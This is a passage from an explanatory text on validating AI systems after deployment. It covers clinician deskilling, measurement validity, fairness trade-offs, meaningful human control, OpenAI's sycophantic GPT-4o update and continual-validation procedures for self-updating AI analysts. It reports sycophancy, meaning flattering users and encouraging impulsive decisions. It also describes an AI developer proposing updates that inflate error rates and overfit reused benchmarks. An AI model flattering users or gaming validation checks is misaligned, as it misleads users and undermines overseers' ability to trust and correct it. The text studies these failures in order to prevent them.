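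*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, did not find the deskilling effect. In it, 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers had taken it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the increase from 31.9% to 36.3% could be due to chance and to differences between doctors.

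The two studies are not fully comparable because they used different software and counted different growths, and the Polish doctors still had AI on other days. Some of the less experienced Norwegians also did very few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced Norwegians, the 95% interval for the odds after AI, compared with before, is 0.76 to 1.12. This is consistent with a moderate loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish study's best estimate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Doctors may therefore lose skill within months, and hospitals should test for this. Neither study covers what happens after years of use.

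Monitoring the software would not detect such a loss, because the software has not changed. Monitoring the doctors' results with AI might not detect it either. In Poland, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, which did not differ significantly from the rate before AI was introduced. The loss would show only when the tool was off, for example if the network failed one night on the constructed hospital's ward.

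### People who learn the rule

People may also change their behaviour deliberately once they know what a system responds to. Perdomo and colleagues treat this problem, known as strategic classification, as a case of performative prediction. In their example, a bank publishes a credit model, and applicants change the features it uses as long as the gain in score is worth the effort. Their actual chance of repaying stays the same. The bank retrains, and applicants adjust again. Retraining converges under the same condition as before, *ε* < *γ*/*β*. Here *ε* is larger when features are easier to change, so a model is more stable if it uses features that are hard to fake.

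Patients can do this as well. Fybish and Susnjak suggest that people who know that "high-risk" patients get extra follow-up care after leaving hospital might exaggerate their symptoms. In the constructed hospital, a tired nurse might discover that a breathing rate of 24 triggers an alert and 23 does not, and start rounding down. Monitoring could reveal an unusual number of readings just below the threshold, but only if somebody checked each input separately. If developers also train on users' reactions, such as dismissed alerts, the next version can learn the nurse's habit directly.

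An attacker invalidates a test result more thoroughly than ordinary use does, because the attacker chooses the inputs. A fraud filter that misses one in 10,000 ordinary attempts has a failure rate of 0.01%. If an attacker finds an attempt that works and repeats it, the failure rate for that attacker can approach 100%, even though the model hasn't changed and the original test was accurate.

### Holding some cases back

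Developers cannot use the records to separate a tool's accuracy from its effects unless some people go without the tool. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a randomly chosen group whose clinicians see no score and give the usual care. Developers then train the next model on data from this group.

If the hypothetical hospital runs the tool on 200 of its 1,000 patients without showing staff the alerts, the tool should flag about 40 of them, of whom 16 (40%) deteriorate. Among the other 800 patients, whose alerts staff do see, it flags 160, of whom 32 (20%) deteriorate. The manager can see from these rates that the model is as accurate as before and that acting on its alerts halves the risk. If the tool had simply become less accurate, both rates would be 20%.

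As a result, about eight patients deteriorate whom an alert would have saved. Using patients whom the tool flagged but nobody treated would avoid this harm, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues explain that it does not work. Doctors had reasons for not treating those patients, who may have looked healthier than their scores suggested.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend holdouts by arguing that they disadvantage only a small group, while a biased update gives everyone a worse score. They calculate the best holdout size for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, assuming that developers refit the score every five years and that the population has 400,000 pregnancies in that time. Using partly synthetic data, they get about 10,000 women, or 2.6%. Under their assumptions, the best size grows more slowly than the population, so larger health systems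 can hold out a smaller share.

A single hospital with 600 admissions a quarter would have only 60 patients in a 10% holdout, of whom about six would deteriorate. This is far too few to train a model or detect a change, so the hospital would have to pool its holdout with those of other hospitals, whose patients and routines differ.

It also matters ethically who bears the risk. The eight patients bear it so that later patients get a better model, and they may never have agreed to that. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that in some settings withholding the score from even one person is unacceptable, and that the hospital must then use a worse model. Whether withholding is justified depends largely on how good the evidence for the tool is. The Nairobi trial left it unclear whether patients benefited, and withholding a tool like that deprives patients of little that doctors know to be useful.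 Once a hospital has good evidence that alerts halve the risk, withholding them is much harder to defend. One compromise is to randomise only patients close to the alert threshold, for whom the benefit is least certain, but this gives no information about the sickest patients.

Causal estimation does not require a hold-out group. Statisticians instead use records of who received treatment to estimate what would have happened without it. For this to work, patients of every kind must have had some chance of going untreated, and the records must include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. If the hospital treats every flagged patient, the data contain no untreated flagged patients to learn from. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) acknowledges that its main accuracy checks assume the estimated treatment effects are correct, which makes the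 checks partly circular. An alternative check needed assumptions that the data did not support.

Better records at least make such estimates more plausible. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes one of the researchers behind the intensive-care simulation recommending that health systems track which individuals a model's predictions have affected. The hypothetical hospital would need to log every alert, who saw it and what they did next. This would mostly take staff time, but a log cannot fully show whether a nurse acted because of the alert or would have acted anyway.

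To protect skills, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Working without AI may be worse for some patients. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found polyps more often with AI, so their patients might be worse off without it, though the experienced doctors' patients probably would not be. Simulation doesn't put patients at risk, but people may be more alert in an exercise than in the middle of a night shift.

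Switching off the alerts in randomly chosen weeks, as in a joint trial, would give the hospital both a comparison group and a measure of the nurses' unassisted work. But a loss of skill would distort the comparison. In the Polish study, the detection rate after the introduction of AI was 25.3% with the software and 22.4% without it, which looks like a gain of about three points. Before the software was introduced, the same doctors' rate had been 28.4%. If their skills really had declined, the apparent gain would only be the recovery of part of a loss that the software had caused. To detect such a loss, the hospital has to measure, before it first switches the tool on, how quickly its nurses recognise deterioration.

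## What counts as ethical behaviour

Verification and validation both compare a system with a standard, so somebody has to define the ethical standard before anyone can test for it. A hospital can time how quickly its nurses recognise that a patient is deteriorating, and few people would dispute that faster is better. Checking whether a warning tool treats patients fairly is harder, because people disagree about what fairness requires, have written down only part of what they expect, and change their views.

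### From a value to a number

In value-sensitive design, designers treat moral values as requirements from the start of a project. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adopt this approach because values can still shape a technology at the design stage, and because engineers need requirements that they can design for. Designers can work down from a broad value to a requirement for a particular setting, and from there to something they can measure. In the constructed hospital, the steps might be:

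1. The value is fairness.
2. The requirement is equal access to care, meaning that equally ill patients should have the same chance of a doctor reaching them in time.
3. The measure is the tool's sensitivity, which may differ by at most five percentage points between patients who speak English well and patients who speak little English.

Each step leaves something out. The requirement omits other things people mean by fairness, such as being able to challenge a decision. The measure covers only the alerts, so the ward could pass even if doctors lose 20 minutes finding an interpreter. The measure also depends on how the hospital records deterioration. If it counts only transfers to intensive care, a patient whose decline nobody noticed won't count as a missed case, and the tool's sensitivity for a neglected group will look better than it is.

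### When cost stood in for need

A poorly chosen measure caused serious harm in American healthcare. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find candidates. By industry estimates, they and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one such algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, along with records of their health and costs.

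The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for their need for care, and did not use race. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which patients qualified for the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

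Both findings can be true because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers to access, discrimination and distrust of the health system as possible reasons. Predicting costs more accurately would not have removed the bias. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

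They also trained three new models in the same way, each to predict something different. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| What the model predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
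| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles between the first row and the last, although all three models look reasonable when judged only by how well they find expensive or ill patients.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. They could consider any patient scoring above the 55th percentile for the programme, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

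The number of chronic illnesses is also an imperfect measure of need, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. But these missed diagnoses would probably make the real gap larger, and blood pressure readings and laboratory tests showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

### Whether a measure captures the concept

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) analyses this case with concepts from the social sciences. Need is a construct, something people cannot observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the intended construct.

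A measure should also be reliable, giving similar results when the construct has not changed. A model that rated teachers by their students' test scores gave a New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, associates random errors with poor reliability and systematic errors with poor validity. Repeating a measurement can average out random errors, but collecting more data does not remove a systematic error.

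Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. The table applies them to cost as a measure of need.

| Aspect | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Mostly, since sicker patients tend to cost more |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, cost also depends on access to care |
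| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? | Agreement with other cost-based tools would prove little |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up a different construct by mistake? | Yes, differences in access related to race |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | Not equally well, since Black patients with the same score are sicker |
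| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people already know about the construct? | It understates known racial differences in health |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Black patients get less help than equally ill White patients |

Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, not pass or fail. Cost does well on the first aspect, which may be why so many developers chose it. The developers could have found the problem before release by comparing the scores with health records instead of looking only at costs. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that construct validity still receives limited attention in AI evaluation.

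### Two fair measures that conflict

Even a careful check of validity cannot settle which concept of fairness to measure. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Their main example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend whether Black or White.

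Both were right, and simple arithmetic shows why. In terms of the warning tool, let the false-alarm rate be the share of patients who stay stable but whom the tool flags anyway. Then, within any group of patients,

odds that an alert is right = odds of deterioration × (sensitivity ÷ false-alarm rate)

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 older patients and 100 of 1,000 younger patients deteriorate, and that the tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% in both groups. It flags 240 older patients, 160 of them correctly (67%), and 170 younger patients, 80 of them correctly (47%). To reach 67% for younger patients without missing more of them, the tool could raise only 40 false alarms, a rate of 4.4% instead of 10%. The hospital can have both equal error rates and equally trustworthy alerts only if the two groups deteriorate equally often or the tool raises no false alarms.

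More data would not resolve this conflict. Jacobs and Wallach argue that it is a disagreement about values, and that presenting it as mathematics hides the choice from the people it affects. On a ward where a missed patient may die and a false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, equal sensitivity probably matters more, but that is a judgement about harms and does not follow from the formula.

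### Rules that engineers can verify

Explicit rules are the easiest standard to check. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) describes a software agent with a ranked list of principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". The agent chooses the action that violates them least. Engineers can use model checking, which examines every possible execution of a program, to prove before release that the agent always follows its ranking. Regulators can also read the rules themselves.

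However, the agent relies on something else to determine which principles an action would violate. Engineers could prove that the hospital's software never delays an alert because of a patient's age, but a proof about "do no harm" would be only as good as the software's predictions of harm. Charisi and colleagues add that such proofs need a symbolic description of whatever the system has learned, and that fully verifying a complex system is probably unrealistic. A proof also cannot show that the rules are the right ones, which is a matter for validation. Rules therefore work best for a few firm prohibitions in situations that designers can foresee.

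### Agreement with experts

People can often judge a case without being able to state the rule behind their judgement. The ethical Turing test relies on this ability. An AI system and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas, and the system passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's. Testers don't need a complete theory of ethics, and they can keep adding cases.

Charisi and colleagues note that the objections to the original Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a human, also apply here. One objection is that a system may make the same choices as an expert for different reasons and then go wrong in a new kind of case. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for mostly scoring final verdicts instead of moral reasoning.

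Test cases can also be too easy if they highlight the morally relevant facts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and Guyot, 2025) compared six leading language models with non-experts and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the non-experts on standard ethical scenarios. But several did significantly worse than humans when they had to pick out the morally relevant facts from irrelevant details, which is closer to what they would face on a hospital ward.

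The experts' judgements may be incomplete as well. MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas, uses philosophers' checklists of what a good analysis of each case should contain. Models' answers covered only about 60% to 75% of this material. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) gave models the philosophers' task of writing the checklists. The checklists of three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' material. In a wider comparison of eleven models, considerations that appeared only in the models' checklists were more than twice as common as those that appeared only in the philosophers'. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' checklists broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general.

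This suggests that the low scores came partly from the task and the checklists. But listing considerations is easier than weighing them. Four much smaller models covered 81.2% to 86.2% of the philosophers' material, nearly as much as the leading models, although their full answers to the dilemmas scored much lower. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify most of the relevant considerations. If so, a checklist score is of little use for judging which model would give better advice. The score alone is also not enough to determine who is mistaken when a model disagrees with the experts.

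### Goals written as a function

Another approach is to express the goal as a mathematical function that the system is designed to maximise. The risk is "perverse instantiation", in which a system achieves the stated goal in a way nobody wanted. In philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, an AI whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their faces into constant smiles.

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, propose a remedy intended for AI with broad, human-like abilities. Classical utilitarianism judges an action by its outcome alone, while their version also takes into account how the outcome came about and how people experience it. In simplified notation, they replace

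*U*(outcome)

with

*U*(starting state, action, outcome; the people judging)

Suppose two hospitals save the same number of patients, one through monitoring that patients agreed to and the other through hidden cameras. If the outcome counts only lives saved, a function that scores only outcomes rates the hospitals equally, but one that also scores the method can rate them differently.

To build such a function, a society would choose a scientific measure of what it values, such as well-being. Because people are poor at predicting how they would feel in a possible future, they would experience it in a simulation, for example in virtual reality, before rating it. The society would keep updating the function as its knowledge and goals changed. Aliman and Kester intend this method to identify what a society should want a system to do, given that society's own goals, and do not present it as a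 theory of what is right.

A published function makes trade-offs explicit. Patients could object to how it weights a missed deterioration against a false alarm, and engineers could test whether the system follows it. However, Aliman and Kester accept that nobody can collect ratings for all possible futures, so any such function is an approximation. A system that optimises strongly for high scores may find the cases where the approximation is wrong. Combining the ratings of people who disagree is also a moral choice, and would remain one even with better simulations.

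### Asking the people affected

If choosing a statistic means choosing between values, the people affected by the result have a good claim to take part in the choice. In the hypothetical hospital, patients, nurses and managers could discuss which errors are worst and which trade-offs they accept. They could also notice missing requirements. For example, a patient who speaks little English might point out that waiting for an interpreter causes more delay than the alert does. Local discussion also guards against what Charisi and colleagues call "cultural imperialism", in which makers build their own society's ethics into a product and sell it to societies that may find those ethics unacceptable.

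Deliberation can lead people to agree on something unjust. The sickest patients may be unable to attend, and a majority may accept a rule that harms a minority, although the law sets a minimum standard. The outcome also depends on who convenes the group and how often. Even after a good discussion, somebody still has to translate the conclusions into requirements and measures before the system can be tested against them.

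The hospital could combine several approaches, using deliberation to choose the requirements and trade-offs, explicit rules for the few things that must never happen, and measures with good construct validity for the rest. Ethicists could review difficult, unforeseen cases.

### Meaningful human control

People also need to be able to hold the system to the standard they have chosen. Meaningful human control is the requirement that a system responds to human moral reasons and that its outcomes can be traced to responsible people. The idea comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person present is not enough, since that person might only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They set out two necessary conditions:

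- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would change accordingly.
- Tracing: people can trace each outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person should understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for it.

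An image classifier violated the tracking condition by distinguishing wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on its test photographs but would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A model that responds to doctors' suspicions instead of the patient's illness has a similar fault. The standard example of tracing is a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. In the Uber test car case, responsibility can be traced past the operator to the people who made her attention the main safeguard.

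Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can have meaningful control over a system and still use it for bad ends. The tracking condition also does not specify whose reasons are relevant. If managers want fewer alerts at night and nurses want more, somebody has to decide between them.

Designers can work towards these conditions through four more concrete properties. For each property, the table shows what the example hospital could test and what it would have to judge.

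| Property | What the hospital can test | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The system has explicit moral limits on its use and stays within them | Whether the software blocks use on the children's ward | Which uses are acceptable |
| People and AI have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities | Whether nurses can predict when the tool will miss a patient | How much nurses need to understand |
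| People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility | Whether a night nurse has the time and permission to override the tool | Whether it is fair to hold that nurse responsible |
| Explicit links connect the AI's actions to people who know they are responsible | Whether records show who set the alert threshold | Whether that person took the consequences seriously enough |

The third property is that nobody's responsibility exceeds their authority and nobody's authority exceeds their ability. Uber's operator, for example, had full authority to brake but a reduced ability to react in time. All four properties are matters of degree, and a system that has them to some extent may still not be under meaningful human control.

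### When the standard changes

Suppose a retrained version of the hospital's tool has a sensitivity of 80% for patients who speak English well and 72% for patients who speak little English, a gap that exceeds the five-point limit. The developers then propose to judge fairness by the share of alerts that are correct. That share is 40% in both groups, so the tool would pass. Because both measures are defensible, reviewers cannot tell from the new standard alone whether the revision is justified or an excuse.

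The cost algorithm is a good example of a justified revision. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted its manufacturer, the manufacturer repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. In a first experiment, the researchers and the manufacturer trained the model to predict an index of health and cost instead of cost alone, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The programme's original purpose, helping the patients with the greatest needs, justified the change. The new standard was also harder to meet, since the existing algorithm failed it.

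The changes to MoReBench are harder to assess. After Zhu and Lazar rewrote the checklists that broke the benchmark's rule, models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average. The benchmark already included the rule, which is a good reason for the revision. But because the revision came after low scores and favoured the models, it needs more scrutiny than one that made the test harder. It would be useful to check whether poor answers still score low on the new checklists.

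The hospital could examine its developers' proposal in several ways:

- It can ask for a reason that does not depend on the test result. If the developers would not have proposed the change had the tool passed, the reason is probably weak.
- It can apply the new standard to older versions of the tool, including rejected ones. If a version that clearly harmed patients would now pass, the standard is too low.
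- It can ask the people who stand to lose, here the patients who speak little English, before it decides.
- It can keep reporting the old measure alongside the new one, and use fresh data for the next test, since the developers chose the new measure after seeing the current results.

Consulting people is less informative if the tool has already changed what they find acceptable. Charisi and colleagues point out that the ethics built into a system can influence the ethics of the society that uses it. After several years with the tool, nurses and patients might accept a gap they would once have rejected, either because they have learned it does little harm or because they are used to it. If the hospital records its reasons for the five-point limit at the start, anyone who later wants to relax the limit will have to explain why those reasons no longer apply.

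## How to decide whether an update may go live

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. The new version had passed OpenAI's update check, a test that a changed version must pass before it replaces the one in use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it passed.

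### Good scores and a model that felt off

OpenAI's developers test many small changes to a model's training separately, combine the promising ones, and then evaluate the combined model. At the time, the evaluation had four parts:

- Offline evaluations score the model on stored sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness.
- In expert testing, which staff call a "vibe check", people who know the company's guidelines for model behaviour spend a lot of time talking to the model.
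- Safety evaluations focus mostly on harm that malicious users could do with the model's help. They also cover its answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- In an A/B test with a small number of users, OpenAI compares ratings and usage between the versions.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. However, none of the formal tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

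The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding this fault. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. A test that counts the same ratings will tend to favour those answers too. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

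OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have contributed to the sycophancy. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores, and it released the update because users had responded well. OpenAI says that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a somewhat different account, based on interviews with employees. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a messaging channel to discuss the version's sycophancy, and that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back every day,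 which had become an important measure at the company. In both accounts, the metrics outweighed the testers' doubts.

By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see from user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Rolling back an update helps only if the older version is acceptable, and teams rarely test for that when they need to roll back.

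OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release. It also committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence, even when A/B test results look good, and planned to let volunteers try some updates first.

### Three statistical traps

A check that measures the right thing can still fail for statistical reasons. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) describe three ways this happens. They study "AI analysts", software agents that analyse study data and reach a decision. In one example, the agent decides whether a new version of a drug is bioequivalent to the original, meaning that it delivers the active substance to the body in the same way. They want to limit Type I errors, which here means declaring two products equivalent when they are not. By convention,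 this may happen in at most 5% of the studies in which the products are not equivalent.

Parts that are valid on their own can produce more errors when combined. For example, two standard tests for equivalence each have an error rate near 5%. An agent that tries the second test whenever the first fails to show equivalence has an error rate of 5.87%, because it has two chances to find equivalence wrongly. In the worst case, the error rates add, so ten tests at 5% each could reach 50%. The increase here is small because the two tests mostly err on the same studies. Developers who checked only the individual tests would miss this increase.

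Bad updates also accumulate chances. If a check lets a bad update through with probability 5%, and all of *G* proposed updates are bad, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᴳ

If every update is bad, the probability that at least one is approved exceeds one half after 14 updates and reaches 92% after 50. The hypothetical hospital updates its tool quarterly, so 14 updates take three and a half years. Assuming that every update is bad is pessimistic. If only 5 of the 50 are bad, the probability falls to 23%, which is still high for a tool that patients depend on.

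The third trap is reusing a benchmark. If developers test every version on the same stored cases and use the results to design the next one, later versions will fit the peculiarities of those cases. In an extreme example, an agent follows a sound method on every stored case and declares equivalence on all others. It passes the benchmark, but its error rate on new data is 100%.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how much benchmark reuse matters. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies types of forest cover. The candidate that scored best on 2,000 stored cases replaced the current program if it did better. The researchers then tested every accepted change on 50,000 cases that had not been used in the search. Over 30 runs, 75 of about 390 accepted changes (19%) had brought no improvement.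 With a larger benchmark of 10,000 cases, the number was still 71.

Their remedy, REUSE, lets the language model see only whether a change was accepted, not the scores. It also requires stronger evidence as the search goes on, because even yes-or-no answers reveal something about the stored cases. REUSE accepted no false improvements, but the final programs were about equally good with and without it, with accuracy 7.02 and 7.04 points above the starting version, respectively. Without REUSE, the false acceptances did little harm because the real improvements outweighed them. The researchers also note that reused benchmarks often lead to less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. Reusing the stored cases may be tolerable if a developer cares only about the end result, but it is harder to defend when people rely on every version along the way.

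Developers of medical AI have a strong reason to reuse test data, because doctors have to label the data. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) accounts for this reuse by treating all possible sequences of approvals as branches of a tree and limiting the probability of even one wrong approval anywhere in the tree.

### Continual validation

For AI analysts, Sun and colleagues propose a procedure that avoids all three traps, which they call continual validation. Anyone may propose an update, including the agent itself. A separate validator tests it on simulated studies, for which the right answer is known. In the drug example, each scenario fixes a true difference between the products that is too large for equivalence, along with details such as the number of volunteers and how many drop out. Whenever the agent declares equivalence in such a study, it has made an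 error. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the version. The validator fixes everything that can affect a decision. If the version uses a kind of information that the existing scenarios do not vary, the validator adds scenarios that do.
2. Simulate fresh cases. The validator generates new studies in every scenario only after the freeze, so the proposer cannot have fitted the version to them.
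3. Compute an upper bound on the error rate. The validator counts the errors in each scenario and works out the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with that count. This extends the calculation for a perfect driving record to records that contain some failures.
4. Spend part of an error budget. For update number *r*, the probability that the bound is too low may be at most *δᵣ*, which shrinks in proportion to 1/*r*².
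5. Deploy the update or keep the old version. The update goes live only if the bound is within the limit in every scenario. An update that fails still uses up its share of the budget, so a proposer gains nothing by submitting the same version again and again.

The total budget *δ* is the highest acceptable probability that a version above the limit will ever pass, over the system's whole life. Sun and colleagues set it at 0.5%. They reserve a part *δ*₀ of 0.1% for checking a reference analysis, a standard statistical method that the validator runs on the same simulated studies for comparison. The updates share the remaining 0.4%:

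*δᵣ* = 6(*δ* − *δ*₀) / (π²*r*²)

The first update gets 0.243%, the second 0.061% and the tenth 0.0024%. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the shares never add up to more than the 0.4% budget, however many updates follow. If each update got 0.01%, the budget would run out after 40 updates.

To state the theorem, let *e*(*vᵣ*, *θ*) be the true error rate of version *vᵣ* in scenario *θ*, and let *α*′ be the limit. Then, for any sequence of updates,

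Pr(some *vᵣ* ever passes although *e*(*vᵣ*, *θ*) > *α*′ in one of its scenarios) ≤ *δ*₀ + *δ*₁ + *δ*₂ + … = *δ*

A bad version can pass only if the bound is too low in the scenario where that version does worst. Because the cases are fresh, the probability of this is at most *δᵣ* for update *r*, provided the figures for the reference analysis are right. The probability that a bad version ever passes is therefore at most the sum of the shares *δᵣ*. This holds for any proposer, including one who learns from every earlier decision or tries to get a bad version approved.

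The limit *α*′ is 4.52% instead of 5%, which leaves room for the 0.5% risk that a bad version is in use. Each decision then has at most a 5% chance of being a Type I error, provided the real study resembles one of the scenarios.

Later updates need more simulated studies, but the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/*δᵣ*. In one setting, if a version never declares equivalence where the reference analysis would not, it needs 1,414 simulated studies per scenario as the first update and 4,050 as the thousandth. A good version can still fail, and one whose true error rate is exactly at the limit almost always will, because no amount of simulation can show that the rate is not slightly above the limit.

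### Two experiments with an AI developer

Sun and colleagues tested the procedure on the drug analyst and on a second agent, which decides whether a company should launch a new product feature after a 14-day A/B test. The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds. Each update was meant to increase the agent's power, which is the probability that it recognises products that really are equivalent or features that really help. The researchers ran each approval method 20 times and estimated the true error rates with separate simulations.

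| Approval method | What an update needs | Drug analyst: runs that ever exceeded 5% | Product analyst: runs that ever exceeded 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | Nothing | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Improvement test | Evidence of greater power | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Static benchmark | A low enough error bound on stored cases | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Learn then Test | A place on a list of settings tested in advance | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
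| Continual validation | A low enough error bound on fresh cases | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Without validation, the error rate reached 9.8% for the drug analyst and 18.3% for the product analyst. With continual validation, it stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4%, respectively. The improvement test allowed an error rate of up to 81.7% for the product analyst. An agent that recommends launching more features will also recommend more of the good ones, so a test of power alone favors agents that recommend launches too readily. OpenAI's A/B test had a similar weakness, since it rewarded answers that people liked.

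A validator that rejected everything would also keep errors low, so the researchers compared the final power with the power an ideal validator could have reached by approving only valid updates that increased it. Continual validation reached 82% of that power for the drug analyst and 96% for the product analyst. Learn then Test reached 52% and 80%, because it can approve only what is on its list, which rules out updates such as a new decision rule.

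In one run, the developer proposed looking at the A/B results every day and launching as soon as they were good enough. This gives a useless feature many chances to look good by luck, and it raised the error rate to 17%. The validator rejected the update, and the developer then wrote a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence and adjusted the threshold for the last day. The final version had an error rate of 4.3%. Of the 30 updates that the validator rejected for the product analyst, 28 were above the limit and two were slightly below it.

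The static benchmark did slightly better than continual validation on the product analyst, with 98% of the attainable power and no violations. All six updates that would have exceeded 5% did so in scenarios the benchmark covered. For the drug analyst, the harmful updates exceeded 5% in scenarios missing from the benchmark. The advantage of continual validation in these experiments therefore came largely from adding scenarios when an update used new information. Ten rounds may be too few for a developer to overfit a large set of stored cases, so the experiments provide little evidence about that danger.

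### Slow decline through small losses

Continual validation holds every version to the same limit. Developers often compare a new version with the current one instead, and accept a small loss on one measure if another improves. This is reasonable for a single update, but the losses can add up. Suppose the constructed hospital accepts any retrained model whose sensitivity is at most two percentage points below the current model's. Starting from 80%, eight quarterly updates could each pass and together lower sensitivity to 64%. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep", which can occur when they test each new drug against the most recently accepted one and require only that it not be much worse.

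*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates the same problem for diagnostic software. It responds to an FDA proposal to let manufacturers agree rules for future updates in advance, which was a forerunner of today's predetermined change control plans. In the simulations, an update is acceptable if it improves either sensitivity or specificity and worsens the other by at most five points.

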